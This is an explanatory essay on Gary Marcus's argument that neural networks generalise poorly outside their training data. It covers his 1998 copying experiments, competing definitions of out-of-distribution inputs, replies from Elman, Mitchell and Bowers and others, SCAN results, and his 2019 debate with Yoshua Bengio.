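# Gary Marcus's critique that neural networks fail outside their training distribution

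## What it means to go outside the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks trained from examples generalise well to cases near those examples but unreliably to cases far from them. He argues that this is because such networks lack operations over variables, which are rules such as "copy x" that work for any x, familiar or not.

Marcus's claim applies only to some neural networks. In the preface to *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) complained that audiences took him for an enemy of all neural networks, when he was "opposed only to a particular subset" of them, those that start with little built-in structure and learn by back-propagation. The claim also depends on what counts as "far" from the training data. At least three measures of this distance are in use, and they give different results even in very simple cases.

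### How a network learns from examples

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its own activation. Marcus illustrates this with two input units that feed one output unit, which switches on (takes the value 1) when its total reaches 1. If both weights are 1, the output switches on when either input is on, so the network computes the logical "or". If both weights are 0.5, the output switches on only when both inputs are on, so the same wiring computes "and". Larger networks have layers of hidden units between input and output, which let them compute functions that the small network cannot, such as "one or the other but not both".

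Nobody has to set the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and a training set, which pairs inputs with the outputs they ought to produce. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the training set holds pictures of faces, each with the sex of the person shown. After each example a learning rule compares the network's output with the target and adjusts the weights slightly. For a network without hidden units the rule is:

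change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × activation of the input unit

Suppose the "and" network has to learn "or", with a learning rate of 0.1. On the input [1 0], its total is 0.5, so it outputs 0 when the target is 1. The first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. After five rounds it is 1.0 and the output is correct. The second weight has not changed, because its input unit was off each time. Marcus built much of his 1998 argument on this detail. The same rule can't be applied directly to hidden units, because the training set contains no targets for them. Back-propagation works backwards from the output to estimate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, then changes the weights feeding that unit in much the same way.

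Generalisation is what a trained network does with inputs that were not in its training set. The training examples alone never determine what it should do with them. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) gives the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8 and asks what should follow from 7. Most people would answer 7, but the function "repeat even numbers, subtract one from odd numbers" fits the four pairs just as well and gives 6. Neither answer is a logical error. Marcus is interested in which answer a learner prefers, and whether a network's preferences match a person's.

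### Operations over variables

The person who answers 7 seems to have taken "copy x" from the examples. *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003 paperback), explains copying with buckets. One bucket stands for x and another for y, and the water in each is the variable's current value. Copying x into y means pouring the water from the first bucket into the second. If x needs several buckets, such as one for each kind of coin in a pocketful of change, each is poured into its counterpart. Computers copy each bit this way, in parallel. An 8-bit processor will copy a string of eight 1s correctly even if no earlier string ended in 1, because the instruction does the same thing whatever the register holds.

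A table of remembered pairs, by contrast, may give all the same answers for the entries it contains but gives none for other inputs. Marcus accepts that a network can be wired to copy its input. If each input unit is connected to its own output unit with a weight of 1, the network has essentially the same wiring as a copying circuit in a computer. His dispute is over what training produces when the examples cover only some of the possible inputs.

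### Three senses of "outside"

For that dispute, Marcus needed to distinguish inputs covered by the training examples from all others. In his 1998 paper, he treats each input as a list of features that are either on or off. A feature together with its setting, such as "animate: yes", is a feature value. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in the training set, in whatever combination, and outside it if even one is new.

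A common definition in machine learning is geometric. It treats inputs as points, and a new input is outside the training data if it lies outside the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Statisticians instead use a definition based on the source of the data. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) distinguishes new cases drawn from the same population as the training data from cases drawn from a new population. In this sense, an input is out-of-distribution if the source of the training data would never or very rarely produce it.

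In this example, the training set contains only two inputs, [101] and [011]. The table classifies three other inputs by each definition, under two assumptions about the source.

| Input | Training space | Convex hull | Probability if the source produces only [101] and [011] | Probability if the source produces all eight strings equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [111] | inside | outside | 0 | 1/8 |
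| [110] | outside | outside | 0 | 1/8 |
| [½ ½ 1] | not defined | inside | 0 | 0 |

The training inputs, [101] and [011], both end in 1, so the final 0 in [110] is a new feature value and puts that input outside the training space. [111] is inside the training space because each of its values appears in the same position in at least one training input, and only the combination is new. The convex hull is much smaller. It is the line segment between the two training points, where every point has the form [t, 1−t, 1]. [110] is outside the hull because it ends in 0, and [111] is outside because t and 1−t cannot both equal 1. If the source produces only the two training strings, both inputs are also outside the training distribution. [110] is therefore outside by all three criteria, and [111] is outside by two.

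Marcus made nearly this point in a footnote, where he used the same vectors and noted that the training space includes items that are not linear combinations of the training items. So he distinguished his boundary from a geometric one from the start.

The last column shows that the statistical sense also differs from Marcus's. If the source produces all eight strings but the training set happens to contain only two of them, [110] is in distribution but outside the training space. The geometric and statistical senses also differ from each other. The midpoint [½ ½ 1] is in the hull, though a source of whole digits never produces it, and *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions (2022)* warns that a hull may contain large areas with no training observations. Conversely, *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate? (2022)* cautions against treating every sample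 outside the hull as out-of-distribution.

The 1998 definition is the only one whose boundary depends on how the designer encodes the input. If every word has its own unit, any new word is outside the training space. If the units stand for sounds in particular positions, a new word is inside the space as long as each of its sounds appeared in the same position during training.

### Why new data almost always fall outside the hull

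Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the geometric sense to ask how often new data fall inside the hull. They begin with a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this figure only gives the scale because the theorem concerns a limit. The threshold for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions, is far higher.

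In three standard collections of real images, too, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the researchers included more pixels. Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether a trained network rearranges the data so that new items land between old ones, using the 512 internal features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but with 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. They concluded that working image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, and that whether test data fall inside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx) (2020)* had already noted that with data of high intrinsic dimension, generalisation requires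 extrapolation in this sense even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Balestriero and colleagues mean something different by "extrapolate" than Marcus does, so their finding that networks extrapolate constantly and do well does not refute his claim that networks extrapolate badly. When inputs are made of 0s and 1s, no new input is ever in the hull of the old ones, because a weighted average of 0s and 1s is 1 only if every digit averaged is 1, and 0 only if every digit is 0. They use this fact in an artificial data set made of the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Marcus's 1998 inputs were also corners of such a cube. He told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that his networks, trained on even numbers in binary form, could handle some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. All of those test numbers, including the ones the networks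 handled, were outside the hull.

Marcus could therefore accept the 2021 result in full. It does not support him either, because it concerns where new points lie and leaves open what a network does with a feature value that was absent from its training data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation (2024)* divides the region outside the hull in two, according to whether a point is still on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the training points. This finer division still misses the difference that mattered to Marcus. In the example, the flat space is the line through [101] and [011], and both [111] and [110] are off it, so they end up in the same class again.

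A reply to the 2021 paper, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), bears more directly on "near" and "far". Bonnasse-Gahot trained small image classifiers, then compressed the activity of their 128-unit last hidden layer to see how few dimensions would preserve their accuracy. Eight were enough, and sometimes four, and in that few dimensions nearly all the test images were inside the hull. With 16 dimensions only about half were, which made it possible to compare hull membership with distance as predictors of accuracy. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier got an image right, but hull membership did not do so reliably. Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as support for the picture of networks in Marcus's later work. The result supports the graded claim that accuracy declines with distance, for small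 classifiers whose test images came from the same collections as their training images, but the study did not test Marcus's 1998 claim of a sharp boundary.

### From "training space" to "outliers"

Marcus's wording has moved towards the graded claim. The definition in the 1998 paper is all or nothing, though the paper says that one can think "informally" of generalisation inside the training space as interpolation and outside it as extrapolation. In *The Algebraic Mind*, the training space is the area in which the training set "is clustered", which sounds like a matter of degree, although his worked example still depends on a digit that never took the value 1. In 2024, Marcus wrote in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers", that it fails on things "far enough from the space of trained examples", and that people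 now call this the problem of distribution shift. A year later, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he called it "the training distribution argument that I have been making since 1998" and counted the failures of 2025 language models on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, as further evidence for it.

Marcus's argument about outliers is different from his 1998 argument about the training space. His leading example of an outlier in 2024 was a crash in which a driver-assistance system encountered an overturned double trailer. According to the computer scientist Phil Koopman, the system's training pictures had not included one. The scene was unusual, but if the features are the brightness levels of single pixels, the picture very probably contained no value that the training pictures lacked, which would put it inside the training space by the 1998 definition. Marcus links the two arguments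 by saying that handling outliers "often requires" going beyond a space of training examples, but this still allows for many outliers that don't require it.

"Distribution shift" is a broader term still. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data (2025)* counts concept drift as a form of it. In concept drift, the inputs stay familiar but the right answer changes, as when a word that used to express disapproval becomes slang for something good. "Outlier" has no agreed definition, as *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* acknowledges, but it usually means an observation so different from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it.

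The looser version is also harder to test. Anyone who knows the training set and the encoding can check whether a feature value occurred in training, but deciding whether a case is "far enough" away requires a measure of distance chosen in advance, like the one Bonnasse-Gahot used. Without one, any result can be explained afterwards by calling the case far or near. Evidence about one version also doesn't automatically apply to the other. If a model fails on an oddly altered word problem made of ordinary words, that is evidence for the claim about outliers but not for the 1998 claim. Nor does a model refute the 1998 claim by correctly handling a rare scene made of familiar features.

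Researchers who control the training data can still draw something close to the older line between inputs inside and outside the training space. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? (2025)* tests models on short strings of letters. After training on A P P L, the string P A L P counts as "compositional" because it has the same letters in a new order, and A P P Y counts as out-of-distribution because Y is new. These labels still depend on how the letters are encoded. If a feature is a letter in a particular position, then P in first place is as new as Y, and both strings are outside Marcus's training space. *At the Edge of Understanding (2026)* notes that it is hard to say which inputs are out-of-distribution for a model pretrained on much of the web.

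## The argument of 1998 and "The Algebraic Mind", and the first replies

Marcus used the boundary of the training space to argue against eliminative connectionism, the view that neural networks explain the mind without symbols or variables. He argued that people extend some rules to items they have never met before, that the networks psychologists were then using could do the same only by generalising outside their training space, and that those networks cannot generalise outside it. He concluded that they do not explain this human ability, but left open that they might explain others, such as motor control and memory. He also hoped to revive implementational connectionism, which studies how networks could carry out symbol manipulation.

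### The rules that people extend

These rules are universal one-to-one mappings, which hold for every member of a class and give each input its own output. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus shortens "universally quantified one-to-one mapping" to UQOTOM. Copying a number is such a mapping, and so is adding -ing to a verb. Someone who has just met the verb "to outgorbachev" can form "outgorbacheving". Sorting numbers into odd and even is not one-to-one, because many numbers share each answer. Marcus chose one-to-one mappings because each new input needs a new output, which a learner cannot produce from memory or by assigning the input to a category it already knows.

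Marcus's evidence that people can generalise beyond their training examples varies in quality. In a controlled experiment by Tomasello and Olguin, which he cites, children under 23 months heard a nonsense noun only as the subject of sentences and then used it as an object. For the paper's central copying task, he had only "informal testing" of adults. He also does not claim that people generalise freely in every case. Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan secretly altered the feedback that people received when pointing at one or two places on a screen. People adjusted their aim mostly near those places, and the adjustment shrank rapidly with distance.

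### Copying even numbers

The second premise depends on how a model encodes its inputs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree model had one unit for each person and learned facts such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria and Arthur". After training on 100 of its 104 facts, it got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. Those four facts concerned people already in the training set. A new person needs a new unit, which is outside the training space. Anyone who hears that the sibling of Cain is Abel can infer that the sibling of Abel is Cain. According to Marcus, the model can imitate that inference only for people it has been heavily trained on.

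To test the third premise, he built a network with 10 input units, 10 hidden units and 10 output units, and trained it to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it learned to copy them all. When he trained it on only the even numbers, which end in 0, it did not copy the odd ones. For an input of ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference. Adults who saw a five-digit version consistently expected 11111 to give 11111.

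Marcus considers the network's answer a perfectly reasonable induction, since the last digit of the output was never 1 in the training set, but people make a different induction.

### Why the last digit stays at 0

The explanation lies in the equations of back-propagation. A weight into an output unit still changes by the learning rate times an error times the activation of the sending unit, but the error now has an extra factor:

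error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The tenth input unit is 0 in every even number, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. Marcus calls this input independence, because the other nine input units don't affect those weights.

The tenth output unit does learn, but its response is wrong for odd numbers. Its target is always 0, so its error signal is always negative. Suppose its output is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and a hidden unit that feeds it has an activation of 0.8. The error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, and the weight falls by 0.01. In standard networks of this type, the activations of hidden units are always above 0, so each example lowers every weight from the hidden layer into the tenth output unit, and its output falls towards 0. The other nine output units learn to follow their inputs, but the equations for the tenth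 don't include their targets, outputs or weights, so their learning doesn't help it. Marcus calls this output independence, and he calls the two properties together training independence.

The derivation is stronger for outputs than for inputs. If a designer codes "off" as −1 instead of 0, the sending unit's activation is no longer 0 and its weights do change. Marcus believed that an input unit that never helps predict the output still learns, in effect, independently of the others, but he called this an "as-yet unproven corollary".

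### Does wider experience help?

A person has years of experience before attempting the copying task, while the network has none. Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind would not make up for this, because training on "an X is an X" with 999 words does not help the output unit for the thousandth. He then tested whether a different kind of experience would help.

Marcus first trained the ten-digit network to copy all the numbers, including the odd ones, so that the tenth input unit was often active. Then he trained the same network to reverse strings, so that 11001 becomes 10011, but only on even numbers. It did not reverse the odd ones. This again follows from the equations, because reversal moves the last digit to the front, so the first output unit's target was always 0 in this second round. In the book, Marcus describes a similar network with an extra input unit that switched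 it between copying four digits and inverting them. It was trained to invert all 16 strings but to copy only those with a 0 in one particular position, and it could not copy 1111.

People seem to have no such difficulty. After seeing WXH become HXW and HKX become XKH, they turn SOC into COS, although S, O and C did not appear in the examples. Marcus concluded that generalization depends on the training space of the particular function. Experience with a unit in one task does not carry over to another.

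He found the same with words. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman designed the simple recurrent network, which takes in a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, using extra units that hold a copy of its previous hidden activity. Marcus trained one with 40 hidden units on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then tested it on "a blicket is a ...". People tend to supply "blicket". The network did not activate the unit for "blicket", but activated words such as "rose" or "tulip", or no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights. Training it on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help.

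### Seven-month-old infants

Adults might owe their ability to long practice with language, so in 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants. As Marcus describes it in the book, each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infant then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers timed how long it looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The result was the same in a second experiment, which removed a possible clue in the consonants. In a third, which compared AAB with ABB so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Elman's network, trained on the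 same material, could not predict how the new sentences would end.

Later studies have undercut this result. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average effect in that meta-analysis as 0.25 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments. It also reports a new preregistered study in 30 laboratories, which used new syllables and tested infants between five and twelve months old. Among the 650 infants in the main analysis, looking times for familiar and unfamiliar patterns did not differ significantly, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence for no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning.

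The new study was not an exact replication, but a sample that large would very likely have shown an effect of the original size. The 1998 argument still stands, because its first premise requires only that adults extend the rules. But the result removes an important piece of evidence for Marcus's further claim that people are born with the machinery for doing so.

### Elman's reply

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), objected that "outside the training space" could mean two different things, one of which is a new perceptual feature. A network cannot respond sensibly to an input unit that its training never used, and Elman thought this no more a flaw than the corresponding limit in cats, which fail to develop neurons sensitive to horizontal stripes if they grow up without seeing any. He added that infants in an experiment hear syllables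 that are new to the experiment but consist of sounds they know well. The comparison with cats fits the even-number simulation but not string reversal, where copying had already made full use of the tenth input unit.

Elman was more interested in another meaning of the phrase, a familiar word in a new role. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 10,000 training trials, the network nevertheless predicted "boy" as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to". The word had otherwise appeared in much the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the hidden units had come to represent all four words similarly. Marcus replied that this was a different ability. He argued that the mapping is not one-to-one, since many words can follow "the girl talks to", and that the test stayed inside the training space.

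Marcus and Elman had seen similar behaviour in their networks and judged it differently. In one simulation, Marcus trained a network on "Susan" and "Mary" in the same contexts, and after "John blickets" it activated both to about 0.7. He then trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, and the activation of "Mary" fell. He took this as a failure, since a person who keeps hearing that sentence would not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". Elman also found that his network stopped predicting "boy" as an object if training went on long enough without "boy" in that position. He counted this as a strength, because some gaps in a language are real. One can say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice". Other gaps are accidental, so neither response is right in every case.

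Elman also pointed out that giving each word its own unit is unrealistic, and that a network can represent words by overlapping patterns instead. Marcus answered that overlapping patterns can be ambiguous when a network has to indicate several words at once. If the codes for four words are 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, then activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two. Overlapping codes also don't help when a new item contains a feature that was absent from training.

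### Overlap inside the network

The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut challenged the infant study in 1999. They accepted that a network generalises to a new item only if the item activates some of the units whose weights earlier training changed. But they argued that this overlap need not exist in the input, because networks learn internal representations, and two items with no input features in common can come to activate the same hidden units.

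Marcus answers this kind of objection by treating hidden units as "quasi-input" units. Each output unit still has to learn its own weights from the hidden units, independently of the other output units, however well the hidden units recode the input. This answer is convincing for copying, because a better hidden code does not cause an output unit to learn to switch on if its target has always been 0.

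The answer is weaker for the infant experiment, because the infants only had to react differently to two patterns, not produce a new syllable. A network can have one output unit for each pattern and train both fully. It would still need overlap between the familiar and new syllables at its input, which an infant's earlier experience of speech could supply. Marcus and his colleagues tried to rule this out by making the test syllables differ in features, such as the voicing of consonants, that had not varied in the first two minutes. This did not control for the speech the infants had heard in the seven months before the experiment.

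### Networks that share weights

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, showed that networks can generalise without overlapping features, which both sides had assumed were needed somewhere in the network. They used convolutional networks, which are standard in image recognition and apply the same set of weights at every position of the input. For the copying task, they compared an ordinary network with a convolutional one, each with five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. They trained both on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the 16 odd ones, repeating this 100 times from different random weights. The ordinary network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly on average. The convolutional network copied all of them, because what it learned at the first four positions also applied at the fifth.

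They treated the infant patterns in a similar way, but shared the weights across words instead of positions. For each of 12 words, the network recorded where the word occurred in the sentence. In "wo fe wo" the record for "wo" is 101, as it would be for any word that comes first and last. After training on 32 sentences, the network correctly classified all the sentences made of new words. The same network without shared weights scored 45 per cent, about the same as guessing.

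These results do not contradict training independence. Marcus had applied it to models "in which each connection weight was trained independently", and networks with shared weights do not meet that condition. Mitchell and Bowers write that he correctly identified the limitation. They also note that convolution was almost two decades old when he posed the copying problem, so his argument never covered every kind of network that existed then. However, weight sharing requires the designer to know in advance which things the network should treat alike. Mitchell and Bowers chose positions for one task and words for the other, so neither network had to discover this from its examples.

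### Could anything refute the thesis?

Marcus accepted that some networks generalise outside the training space. In the book, he describes one with a single input unit and a single output unit, each able to take any numerical value. If the weight between them is 1, the network copies every number, including those it was not trained on. Other weights give other functions of the form *mx* + *b*. Apart from some special cases, the network can compute only universal one-to-one mappings, so it could not learn the arbitrary pairings in a phone book. In his view, such a network implements a rule rather than replacing rules, with the unit as the variable, its activation as the value, and the connection as the operation.

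He says the same of models with built-in variable binding, a mechanism that ties a value to a variable. In one family of these models, the units for "Sam" and "seller" fire in the same rhythm to show that Sam is the seller. Critics of his drafts had also proposed a single copying connection that slides along the string from digit to digit. Marcus replied that this was just another form of the program "copy each bit until the string is empty". A convolutional layer does much the same thing at all positions at once, so he could give the same reply to the 2021 copying result.

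Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to recognise the infant patterns with feedback from an external teacher, and Marcus said that they had merely hidden the rule. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), they complained that his thesis looked impossible to refute, because he counted every network that succeeded as symbolic and changed the meaning of "rule" to fit whatever networks turned out to do. Marcus replied that only some networks implement rules and that theirs did not. The rule was in the teacher, which gave a 1 if two syllables matched and a 0 otherwise.

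Marcus had already denied that his argument was the tautology that only systems that handle variables can handle variables. Ordinary networks can represent every function he discusses, including copying, but he claims they lack the built-in structure to learn the right weights from a limited set of examples.

This defence works for the negative part of the thesis. Anyone can train a network with independent weights on even numbers, and if it then reliably copied odd numbers, Marcus would be refuted. The positive part, that any system that succeeds will manipulate symbols, is much harder to test. Marcus proposes comparing a network with a symbolic model in both its predictions and its intermediate states. But he concedes that some symbolic program will match any network, even if it is only the program that simulates the network on a computer. The comparison therefore has to be with a "reasonable"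 symbolic model, a term he does not define.

The network that learned the infant patterns in 2021 is a borderline case. It gives the same answers as the rule "the first item is the same as the third", but it applies a separate copy of the test to each word and has no unit that represents "the first item", whichever word that is. Mitchell and Bowers call this clearly distinct from the use of variables. They also describe shared weights and algebraic rules as two ways to keep the answer from depending on which words fill the pattern.

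## "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" and the 2019 debate with Yoshua Bengio

The networks Marcus tested in the 1990s were small, whereas deep learning uses networks with many hidden layers. It became the leading method in AI after 2012, when a network with 60 million adjustable parameters learned to sort photographs into about a thousand categories from roughly a million examples. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (January 2018), Marcus extended his argument to deep networks. He listed ten concerns: deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference, is opaque, makes little use of prior knowledge, cannot inherently tell causes from correlations, presumes a largely stable world, gives answers that people cannot fully trust, and is hard to engineer with. The concerns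 about data, transfer and stability depend most directly on his claim about extrapolation.

### Data, transfer and a stable world

Marcus illustrates deep learning's need for data with the word "schmister", which he defines as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can work out whether they have a schmister, but deep learning could not learn from a verbal definition and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples. He also cites his infant experiment, which is now much weaker evidence than it was. He links data to extrapolation better when he quotes Hinton and his co-authors on convolutional networks. These networks can recognise an object that has moved across the picture because designers build in that ability. To handle new viewpoints, they need exponentially more detectors or exponentially more labelled training examples. A network that cannot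 extend a regularity to new cases needs training examples that cover those cases.

The evidence on transfer is more direct. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A network that had learned the game failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Jia and Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions by finding the relevant words in a passage. When they added a distracting sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

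Marcus offers little more than an analogy to support his claim that deep learning presumes a largely stable world. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, did well at first but then missed the peak of the 2013 season. It was a fairly simple statistical model, not a deep network, so its failure illustrates a risk for any method that relies on past correlations.

Marcus retells the even-number experiment and says many of the newer problems can be seen as an "extension of this fundamental problem". But he does not rework the 1998 derivation for deep networks. He points out that they still learn by back-propagation, and he accepts that convolution solves one class of similar problems. His case therefore rests on observed failures that resemble the one he had explained, in places only loosely. Moving the paddle may give some pixels values they never had in training, but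 Jia and Liang's distracting sentences consist largely of ordinary words, and training independence does not predict failure on those.

Some researchers hoped to reduce the need for labelled examples by training networks to predict the next frame of a video. In the paper, Marcus thought this useful but expected it to still produce "data hungry systems that lack explicit variables".

### Known commands in new combinations

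Marcus's best controlled evidence about newer networks came from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice", for example, means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one by one, and tested them on commands not in the training set.

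| Test | What was new in the test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the commands | The whole command, but not its parts | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Combinations with "turn left", which training included only as a command on its own | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Combinations with "jump", which training included only as a command on its own | 1.2% |

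The networks did well on random commands without needing many examples. One reached about 93 per cent accuracy after training on only 4 per cent of the commands.

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" helps to explain the failure. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it within longer sequences. JUMP occurred only in response to the single word "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" had become similar to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" resembled no others. This fits Elman's explanation of his own success with "boy", which had shared most of its contexts with similar words. The failure also resembles that of Marcus's even-number network, because the target for JUMP was 0 in every longer command. By the 1998 definition, however, "jump twice" is inside the training space, since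 both words had appeared in training in their usual positions. SCAN therefore shows a weakness that Marcus's derivation does not cover.

Accuracy rose gradually with more examples, from 38 per cent with 8 combined "jump" commands in training to 88 per cent with 32. A person who had learned the rule would not need the extra examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, but later versions of the test gave similar results. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks also had trouble combining "jump", "around" and "right" when they had been trained on all three words in other commands. Convolutional networks did better, though their errors followed no rule.

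### Extrapolation through global structure

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied to Marcus on Twitter that no method extrapolates. In his view, a method that seems to extrapolate has found a representation in which new cases resemble old ones, and is interpolating within it. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues disagreed in *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018). They argued that extrapolation is easier for models with global structure, in which what the model learns in one region of the inputs also constrains its predictions in distant regions. A model that only fits nearby examples lacks this constraint. Halley, for example, extrapolated when he used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took twice as long as any that Newton knew.

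Mitchell and colleagues first showed that Marcus's even-number task is easy to solve, using four modified networks that copied odd numbers almost perfectly. One swapped the codes for 0 and 1, so that the last input unit was always on during training. They called this a "cheap hack", because it stops working if more than one digit is constant. Another converted the digits into a single number and fitted a straight line. This works for numbers of any size but avoids the original difficulty, since the last digit no longer has its own unit. They also conceded that there is no unique solution to the general problem of how to respond to a kind of variation that never occurs in training.

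Their first demonstration with language used the Decomposable Attention Model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so they tested the model on contradictions with the two sentences in reverse order. Its accuracy fell from 85.9 to 78.1 per cent. They then built a version that processes each pair in both orders and adds the results before classifying it as a contradiction or not. Reversing the sentences lowered this version's accuracy only from 85.7 to 85.2 per cent, and it lost less than one point on the whole test set. The second model's stability follows almost directly from its design. The first model's result is more informative because it shows that the model had learned much of the symmetry from examples, but not all of it.

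The second demonstration used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it. These lists can be used to solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The standard version, with 200 numbers per word, solved 53 per cent of a set of analogies. When the researchers replaced a linear step in training with a more flexible one, the score fell to 41 per cent. The change doubled the number of parameters per word, but a flexible version with 100 numbers per word, which had about as many parameters as the standard version, scored only 43 per cent. The linear step therefore helped, though it was likely to do well on a test that involves adding and subtracting these lists.

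Neither demonstration involved a new feature value, so neither tests the 1998 claim. Together they support Marcus's view that fitting examples closely is not enough, but they show that a constraint on the form of a network can achieve some of what he expects from operations over variables. In the sentence experiment, as with shared weights, the researchers had to know the right constraint beforehand.

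### The debate in Montreal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, debated Marcus for two hours on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the AI institute that Bengio directed. *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (Smith, 2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) quotes Marcus as arguing that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic", and Bengio as holding that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

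Marcus and Bengio agreed that current networks generalise poorly out of distribution. Bengio's slides for a conference talk twelve days before the debate, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), put out-of-distribution generalisation at the top of a list of what deep learning lacked, and cited SCAN as evidence. But Bengio was mainly concerned with new combinations of known concepts, including combinations with zero probability in the training distribution. Many of these are inside the training space in Marcus's original sense. Marcus later treated "training space" and Bengio's "training distribution" as the same thing, which made their agreement look closer than it was.

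### Bengio's remedy

Bengio borrowed the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and intuitive, like current deep learning, and System 2 is slow, sequential and logical. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning to System 2 by changing the structure of networks and the way they learn.

Bengio's proposal relied mainly on attention. In an ordinary network, a unit always receives input through the same connections, but attention lets the network calculate which of several elements to take input from in each case. Bengio proposed giving the receiver the element's name as well as its value. The network could then keep track of an object and apply the same operation to whichever object the name refers to.

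He also wanted networks made of modules that interact only occasionally. In one such design, recurrent independent mechanisms, each module has its own internal process and uses attention to choose its inputs. He hoped that a change in the world would affect only a few modules and leave the rest usable.

The same idea underlies his proposal for learning about causes. Suppose that altitude affects temperature. If a network is trained on data from one region and then applied to a more mountainous one, the altitudes will differ, but the relation between altitude and temperature may stay the same. A model that predicts temperature from altitude then needs only a small correction, while one that predicts altitude from temperature needs a larger one. How quickly each model adapts is therefore a clue to which variable is the cause.

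The last part was meta-learning, or learning to learn. An inner process adapts the network to one task, and an outer process adjusts the network so that it adapts well across many tasks. This trains the network to generalise to new conditions.

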